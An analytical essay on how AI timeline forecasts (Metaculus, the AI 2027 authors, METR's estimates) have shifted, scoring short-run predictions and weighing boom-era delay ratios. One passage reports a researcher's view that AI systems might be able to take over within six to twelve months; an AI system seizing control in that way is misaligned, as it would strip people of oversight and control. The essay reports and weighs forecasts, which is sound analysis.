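The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a running median. It has one question about when a general AI system, which needs robotic skills, will arrive, and an easier one about a "weakly general" system. The table compares the medians for both questions with forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

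| Forecast | Start of 2025 | Turn of 2025–26 | Spring or mid-2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2031 | November 2033 | September 2032 | April 2030 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | December 2026 | October 2027 | June 2028 | no figure |
| Kokotajlo, top-expert AI | 2027 | December 2030 | about mid-2029 | no figure |
| Lifland, top-expert AI | 2032 | January 2035 | about mid-2033 | no figure |

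The median for the general question moved more than two years later during 2025 and three and a half years earlier in 2026. The swing may have been wider, because an undated copy of the Metaculus page, apparently from early 2025, shows a median of 4 April 2030. If so, excitement that winter had already moved the date more than a year earlier before it began to move later. The median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is now 15 April 2030, eleven days later than in that copy. Since almost two years have passed, the predicted wait is about two years shorter.

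An earlier move was much larger than these. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median forecast had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a year, apparently between early 2022 and early 2023.

Forecasts for the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, moved quite differently. Around December 2024, users expected the event in December 2026. Around July 2025 they expected it in May 2027, and by mid-2026 they expected it in June 2028. Each time it was about two years away. The old AI predictions also kept a constant horizon, but a much longer one. The new optimism of early 2026 did not bring this date forward, so the mood can't explain both series. The dispute may have shifted from what AI can do to whether anyone will put a single system through all the required tests.

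Newspapers exaggerated how far the *AI 2027* authors had pushed back their forecasts. The scenario put full automation of AI research in 2027 because the authors considered that the single most likely year (their mode). Their medians were later, because full automation could come decades after 2027 but not decades before it. The Guardian and three other newspapers compared the old mode with the date the authors' new model gave with every setting at its median value. One of the four, The Washington Post, also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's own new median. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved back by about two and a half and three and a half years, respectively.

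### Money, models and mood

Changes in the forecasts did not track the AI industry's finances. Most of these forecasts moved to later dates in 2025, even though AI companies' revenue rose almost fivefold that year. Kokotajlo's biggest revision, from roughly 2050 to 2030, came in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The large revisions of November 2026 began nine days before Anthropic sold its shares.

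AI timelines moved with model releases. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in late 2024, and forecast dates moved earlier over that winter. The dates moved later again as people learned the models' limits. According to 80,000 Hours, enthusiasts had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make models better at messy jobs such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from letting models reason for longer, and developers could not repeat that increase on the same scale without many more chips.

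Sentiment changed again after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay published on Martin Fowler's software website, treats that month as the point when AI programming tools became good enough for much harder problems. Two more strong programming models were released on the same day in February 2026.

Forecasters seem to have responded less to how fast AI was improving than to whether it beat their expectations. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that this length was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. Although progress had sped up, Ryan Greenblatt moved his dates later, because he had thought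 that models might be managing eight-hour tasks by August and they weren't. This is a sensible way to revise a forecast, but it means that a later date doesn't show that progress slowed.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is defined as an AI system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the changes based on METR's measurements. But Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task that such a system would need to manage, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. If task length doubles every four months, going from one year to three takes more than six months, so this judgement could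 account for about a third of the change in his date.

Lifland's median forecast moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He later said he thought this was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had earlier built a model that put transformative AI around the 2050s, then moved the date closer. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a blog by a co-author of *AI 2027*, one commenter suspected that social pressure had guided both numbers. Cotra had written that the changes came mostly from thinking and talking, not from new events. The reply was that the first estimate relied on the only study available at the time of how quickly AI software was improving, and that the study's figure was far too low. Both explanations could be true. The changes came before ChatGPT, so the excitement it caused can't have been responsible.

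80,000 Hours thinks opinion probably overshot in both directions, becoming too calm in October 2025 and too alarmed in February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was steadier. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, on a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The people whose revisions make news are a small and unusually attentive group, and informed opinion as a whole has moved less than theirs.

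The latest revision depends heavily on one estimate. In early November 2026 METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for some 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather fire its human researchers than do without it. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029.

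METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate of 1.3 to 3 times the old one. By the same calculation, AI's contribution could be from 1.2 to 2.4, and a figure of 1.2 would give little reason to revise anything.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions to METR's report. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, thought AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others were sceptical.

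Sarma and colleagues argue that the move toward earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, forecasting sites and models of computing power all show it independently. But these sources are less independent than they claim. Metaculus lists the November update from *AI 2027* among the main reasons for an earlier date, and *AI 2027* relies partly on the judgment of other researchers, so one mistaken estimate could move several of the sources at once.

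### Short-run forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, but shorter-term forecasts can. Their accuracy depends on who made them and whether they were about capability, adoption or economic effect.

| Forecast | About | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) for a gold-level score at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | Capability | Gold-level score in July 2025 | Too low |
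| Early 2025, forecasters bullish on AI: scores on a range of tests at the end of the year | Capability | Close on average | Little |
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest person, probably in 2025 and within two years | Capability | Not by late 2026 | Too early |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Adoption | 90–95% at some AI companies by January 2026 | Slightly too early for those companies, much too early elsewhere |
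| Early 2025, the same bullish forecasters: AI companies' revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of the year | Adoption | $30 billion | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: how much AI would speed up AI research by early 2026 | Economic effect | 17% of the forecast | Too high |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Economic effect | Little sign of it in profits by 2026 | Too early |

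Careful outsiders underestimated what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the source of the olympiad figures, also reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that both groups had underestimated how well AI models would do on three standard tests. The pattern continued in spring 2026, when the panel's experts expected that by the end of the year models would be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80% of the time. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The same experts gave an even chance of eight-hour tasks by 2030. If task length doubled every four months, models would reach eight hours less than six months from May, although the model METR measured was unusually strong.

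Company leaders mostly made the opposite mistake, as people with something to sell did in earlier booms. Musk did little to hedge his forecast, but Altman hedged his with "may", so scoring Altman's as a firm prediction is perhaps unfair.

The *AI 2027* scenario is the most detailed boom-time forecast that can be scored. In April 2026 the group behind it estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a delay ratio of about 1.5. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at about 70–90%, a delay ratio of about 1.1 to 1.4. This is quite good for a boom-time forecast, and much better than the carmakers did.

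The average combines very different results, though. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the 65% mainly reflected test scores and data centre construction, while the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of the forecast. AI companies' revenue was at 80% and later overtook the scenario. The 17% is partly due to a revised starting point, because the group has since decided AI was helping researchers less at the start than it had assumed. By November the group thought the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's estimate holds up, the group's worst forecast became one of its best within a few months. In the scenario, the Chinese government had also merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen.

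### A proof and a day's work

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. If the chance was the same in each year until it happened, the forecast implied about a 6% chance in the first year. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day.

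Three days before the proof, Epoch AI, a research group, published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings.

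Someone who saw only one of these results would badly misjudge the technology. The difference fits the explanation for the disappointment of 2025. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, so a model can try as often as needed, but no existing program can check whether a research report makes the right point. Epoch's result covers only one demanding employer's work, and two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Still, most office work is more like Epoch's than like a formal proof, so forecasts of economic effect depend more on results like Epoch's.

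Business figures show a similar pattern. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. A business among the quarter using AI may therefore be using it lightly.

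Workers report large gains. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and its speed by a factor of 3. Respondents recognized that working three times as fast doesn't make the work three times as valuable. Even the lower figures are hard to reconcile with McKinsey's.

Estimates of the speed-up for programmers are just as scattered. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that measured a factor of 1.04 to 1.2 and an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. The METR figure is probably too low, because keen users avoided taking part. Both sets of figures are consistent with workers overestimating their gains, or with real gains being held up elsewhere in the company, as they were in the early electrified factories.

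### Forecasts of job losses

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed, and the five-year mark is in 2030. US unemployment was 4.2% at the time of the interview, so a rise to 10% would put about ten million more people out of work.

The effects so far, if AI caused them at all, are much smaller. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers named AI only as a possible cause. The fall began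 when few firms were using AI, which is a reason for caution about attributing it to AI.

An early effect of AI on employment would probably still appear as weak hiring, since a firm can leave a vacancy open more easily than it can dismiss someone. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect recent graduates' share of hiring at the largest technology companies to stay close to its present low level, and some of them think AI is a reason. Such a change would show up late in unemployment figures. A forecast of job losses would be easier to score if it used hiring of people in their first year of work. Amodei's forecast about "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" could be checked in 2030 if someone now defined which jobs it covers.

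## Whether the boom pattern should push AI timelines later

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2032. Someone who remembers the forecasts for online shopping and driverless taxis may push that date later, perhaps by several years. Whether this is reasonable depends on how closely the forecast resembles those earlier ones, and some AI timelines resemble them much more than others.

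### Reasons to expect a delay

Several things that make forecasts too early are easy to find in AI. The companies with the shortest timelines are also raising the most money, and much of the evidence about their progress comes from them. For example, METR's report of November 2026 led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, supposedly because it might help competitors. METR published the report two weeks before Anthropic sold its shares. METR's estimate may well be right, but outsiders can't check the most useful evidence for it.

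Sceptics have financial interests too. Rodney Brooks, for example, has a robotics company, and contrasts its machines with Waymo's cars, which need remote help. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Financial interest can therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

The best-known argument for slow change comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy, but over decades. ("Normal" is not an insult here, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.) They divide the path from research to effect into four stages:

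- *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models.
- *Innovation* turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
- *Adoption* is the decision to use a product, for instance by people who start making simple apps.
- *Diffusion* is the slower change in organisations, laws and habits that lets people get the full benefit.

The examples of products and early use come from Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages.

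A 2016 forecast about radiology, for example, ignored the later stages. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The Mayo Clinic has since increased its radiology staff by 55%, according to Prospect. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also do much other work.

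Some observers see the same slowness everywhere. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the whole change could take a century. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian Lee Vinsel describes people's use of generative AI as ordinary, "boring even". That may be true of how people use it, but AI companies' revenue is growing unusually fast.

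Brooks thinks people confuse the pace of research with the pace of everything that follows. The artificial neurons in today's systems took their present form by 1960, but they became the dominant method for labelling images only in 2012, and large language models followed roughly a decade later. Once a method works, there is a "gold rush", with major improvements every six months or so, and people start to expect businesses to change just as fast.

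When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these time scales, Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake". He dismissed the idea too quickly, because time scales drawn from memorable cases can't rule out an exception. Brooks's own forecasting record also varies by subject. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2026 he noted that large language models had filled that role in 2023, the earliest year in his range.

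Brooks's predictions about machines in the physical world have held up better. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he declared two of them correct 18 months before they fell due. One was that nobody would deploy a robot before 2028 that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. The other was that nobody would deploy one by then that could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. He had seen no convincing demonstration of either. His record therefore supports later timelines for robots much more strongly than for software.

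He also argues more generally that outside events usually delay a technology. In May 2026 a rocket belonging to the space company Blue Origin exploded during a test and destroyed most of its launch complex. It is hard to imagine an accident that would have put the company a year ahead. A war or a chip shortage could similarly delay AI, so forecasters who assume everything will go to plan will tend to predict dates that are too early, even if they have nothing to sell.

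### Effects and capabilities

Amara's law is about the effects of a technology, while most AI timelines are about capability. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they write that effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They add that nobody should move toward their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, or away from it because of a breakthrough. Their argument therefore gives little reason to change a forecast of when AI will reach a given capability.

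Narayanan and Kapoor even consider AI's capabilities easier to forecast than its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, published the essay "What 2026 looks like". They found its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but thought its predictions about social effects on the whole failed to get even the direction right. The comparison is unusually clean because the same person made both sets of predictions at the same time, but it rests on only one essay.

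Their later writing allows more for surprises. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025 he and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to this. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, and put measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first on the agenda of their new research organisation.

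The delay should apply to some capability dates as well as to effects, because milestones that sound like capabilities sometimes include commercial conditions, as the one for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does.

Slow adoption may also slow progress in AI capabilities. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, a company in *AI 2027* develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated exchanges between research and practical use. The history of ChatGPT fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Greenstein writes that OpenAI's models did not work well at first, in 2019 and 2020, and that long conversations with early users led to new features before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

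Which picture is right probably depends on the task. A model can get all its feedback on proofs from a proof checker, without any customers, but research papers need human judges. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced for one of their tests. A forecast of AI that can do most office work should therefore include some of the delay usually associated with adoption, and a forecast about mathematics should include very little.

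The old forecasts that Mullins scored were not too early on average, but that average excludes predicted events that never happened. Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI yet. The nearest substitute is the record of short-run AI forecasts, in which careful outsiders mostly underestimated progress. Correcting their timelines for that error would move the dates earlier.

### Boom money can bring the event closer

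A boom can shorten forecasts for a good reason, because investors pay for computing power and researchers that a quiet field would not have. Suppose that a milestone needs 1,000 times as much computing power as today's largest systems use. If the power available grows by a factor of *g* every year, the wait in years is

ln(1,000) / ln(*g*).

Using invented figures, the wait is five years with fourfold annual growth during the boom, but it would be 17 years with only 1.5-fold growth. A forecaster who cuts the estimated wait from 17 years to five because of the boom isn't being carried away by excitement.

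But that forecast depends on the boom continuing. If investors lose patience after three years, computing power will have grown 64-fold by then. The remaining factor of about 16 will take nearly seven more years at the slower rate, so the milestone will arrive in almost ten years instead of five. The delay ratio is then about 2, even though the forecaster was wrong only about funding.

The real boom can't continue at its present rate for long. 80,000 Hours calls 2028–2032 a make-or-break period, because until then AI companies can still take chips, electricity and technical staff away from other uses. By 2032, at current growth rates, AI would be using a huge share of all three. The next step might also be to train a single model for $1 trillion or even $10 trillion, and investors would want strong evidence before paying for it. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by about 2032, the chance of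 it arriving in any given year should probably fall, and moving the whole forecast back by a fixed number of years wouldn't reflect that drop.

Sarma and colleagues treat investment as a real signal because investors are risking their own money. Investors in fibre-optic cable and driverless cars were risking their own money too. Extra money makes an event happen sooner only if a lack of money was delaying it, which doesn't seem to have been true of either technology.

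AI has a better record of turning money into capability. 80,000 Hours describes how companies expanded training on text until the gains shrank, then training on human feedback, then training in reasoning. Costs also fall quickly. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question to pass a difficult reasoning test called ARC-AGI-1, and a year later it matched that performance for $11 a question. Nobody knows whether companies will always find something else to expand, but so far it has been a mistake to predict that they won't.

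### AI that does AI research

I. J. Good, whose forecasts grew more cautious as the first AI boom faded, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". If something like this happens, the delays of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to AI timelines. An AI company that uses its own models has no slow customer to persuade, and its staff already know how the product works. Salvaggio notes that by May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software.

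In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two, each leading lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands of workers to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. But these workers would still share a limited number of chips and have to wait for experiments to finish and for power stations to supply new data centres.

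A simple formula shows how much these limits matter. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If AI does half the work of research ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, research would go only twice as fast. If AI could do 90% of the work ten times as fast, research would go 5.3 times as fast, so the share of the work AI can do matters far more than how fast AI does it.

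80,000 Hours gives two reasons to expect a modest figure. Most people at AI companies aren't software engineers, and each improvement is harder to find than the last, so a lab may need a lot of AI help just to keep up its old pace. *AI 2027* originally left the second effect out of its model, and adding it moved the forecast dates back by one to two years.

In a 2026 note, Narayanan distinguishes between handing tasks to AI, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress, none of which guarantees the next. His precedent is software, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects something similar in research, with people doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas.

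Several people who take AI seriously share these doubts. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepts that self-improvement is real but argues that it does not lead to a sudden takeoff. Naam (2026) is also sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and he has not always underestimated fast-improving technologies, since he foresaw the rise of cheap solar power long before most people did.

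These arguments are good reasons to doubt an explosion but weaker reasons to expect a delay. Even a 1.8-fold speed-up, if sustained, would fit six years of research into about three years and four months. But most forecasters with short timelines already assume some acceleration, so their dates would slip if it turned out smaller than they expect.

### How much later?

The forecast of 2032 has a horizon of six years, so the corrected date is 2026 plus six times the delay ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the date alone. Forrester's forecast for online retail had a ratio of 2.4 on the Census figures, which would move 2032 to

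2026 + 6 × 2.4 ≈ 2040.

The date depends heavily on which forecast is used for comparison. If Forrester's forecast included travel, its ratio was 1.6, and the date becomes about 2036. The ratio of 4 for computer chess gives 2050, and the ratio of 0.33 for solar power gives 2028. *AI 2027* had a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.4 by August 2026, which gives 2033 or 2034. It is the closest match because it concerns the same technology in the same boom, but its ratio is based on less than a year and a half.

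Some things that people promise during booms never arrive, and no delay ratio can represent that. A forecaster who is unsure which history will repeat itself can give a weight to each possibility. Let *p* be the chance that the original forecast is sound, *q* the chance that it is early by the online-retail ratio, and the remainder the chance that the event never happens. Assume also that, in the first two cases, the event is equally likely in every year in which it hasn't yet happened. The chance that it has happened after *t* years is then

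*p*(1 − 2^(−*t*/6)) + *q*(1 − 2^(−*t*/14.4)).

| Forecast is sound | Early by a ratio of 2.4 | Never happens | Chance by 2032 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 2032 |
| 75% | 20% | 5% | 43% | 2034 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 35% | 2036 |
| 25% | 60% | 15% | 28% | 2040 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 25% | 2040 |
| 0% | 70% | 30% | 18% | 2052 |

In the third row, someone who puts even odds on the original forecast moves the median by only four years, and still gives human-level AI a better than one in three chance of arriving by 2032. Anyone preparing for it would need to act on that chance, whatever the median is. Using the lower online-retail ratio of 1.6 in this row changes the median only to 2035. Giving a 10% weight to an early arrival like solar power's, with half of that weight taken from each of the first two columns, has about the same effect.

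The chance of "never" matters more. In the last row it is 30%, which makes the median 12 years later than in the row above. On The Economist's figures, roughly that share of technologies fall into a trough and stay there. 30% seems too high for AI, which people already use widely and is still improving. But a forecaster who leaves out "never" is assuming that AI will eventually succeed.

The medians in the middle of the table can mislead, because almost nobody expects the event in exactly those years. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are mistaken, they will probably be "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly wrong, and the same may be true of their opponents. The weights are therefore more informative than the median date. They should change when something happens that one side did not expect, such as expert reviewers accepting papers by AI agents. Sarma and colleagues suggest that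 long timelines would also need revising if AI completed software projects of several weeks on its own or automated more than half of AI research. A collapse in investment would instead support long timelines.

### Counting the same delay twice

None of these corrections makes sense for a forecast that already includes one. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster first thought of 2030, then remembered earlier booms and multiplied the four-year wait by 1.5, and so published a date of 2032. If the right ratio is 2.4, the corrected date is 2026 + 4 × 2.4, or about 2036. A reader who multiplies the published six-year wait by 2.4 gets about 2040, which is 3.6 times the original wait.

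Correcting for the same delays twice is a real risk with timelines from outside the industry. Multiplying the 24-year wait behind the Forecasting Research Institute panel's conditional median of 2050 by 2.4 gives 2084, but the panel's members presumably already knew about procurement, regulation and earlier AI booms when they made their forecasts. *AI 2027* likewise already includes one to two years for research getting harder, so that delay shouldn't be added again.

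Readers usually can't tell how much delay a forecast date already allows for. Forecasters could help by publishing two dates, one for when the technology would be ready if everything went to plan and one that allows for setbacks. Readers could then apply a historical ratio to the first date.

### Which AI timelines look like past boom-time forecasts

In past booms, the forecasts that turned out to be too early were mostly about adoption or economic effects within about ten years, and came from people with something to sell. AI timelines can be compared with them on what they predict, how far ahead they look, and whether the forecaster has something to sell.

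| Timeline | Milestone | Source | Years ahead when made | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei: unemployment of 10–20% by 2030 | Economic effect | Head of an AI company | 1–5 | Very close |
| Lab leaders: AGI by about 2030 | Capability, loosely defined | Heads of AI companies | 2–5 | Close |
| Metaculus: general AI in 2030 | Capability, including robotics | Users of a forecasting site | 3–4 | Partial |
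| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Capability inside AI labs | Forecasting group | About 1 | Partial |
| Survey of AI researchers: every task by 2047 | Capability | Thousands of researchers | About 24 | Slight |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel: 2050, if this century | Capability, but on sale | Outside experts | 24 | Slight |

Amodei's unemployment forecast is the best candidate for a correction like the one for online retail, because it requires all four of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages to happen within five years. Multiplying that five-year limit by 2.4 moves the date from 2030 to 2037. That is still fast by the standards of *AI as Normal Technology*, and a recession could raise unemployment sooner for reasons unrelated to AI.

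The lab leaders' dates for AGI come from the same kind of source but depend on fewer stages, so a smaller correction seems fair. Their definitions are a bigger problem than their incentives, because a company that can decide afterwards what counts as AGI may never have to admit that its forecast was too early.

The Metaculus forecast should get an extra delay because it includes a robotics requirement. Brooks expects robot hands in general use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and his predictions about robots have held up well. If he is right, the forecast could be many years too early even if AI reaches a human level at everything that doesn't need a body.

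The AI Futures Project's forecast horizon is so short that applying a ratio hardly matters. Multiplying one year by 2.4 moves the date from 2027 to 2029, which is well within the group's own uncertainty about how much AI is speeding up research. Checking the METR estimate behind the forecast is more useful, starting with the evidence that Anthropic redacted.
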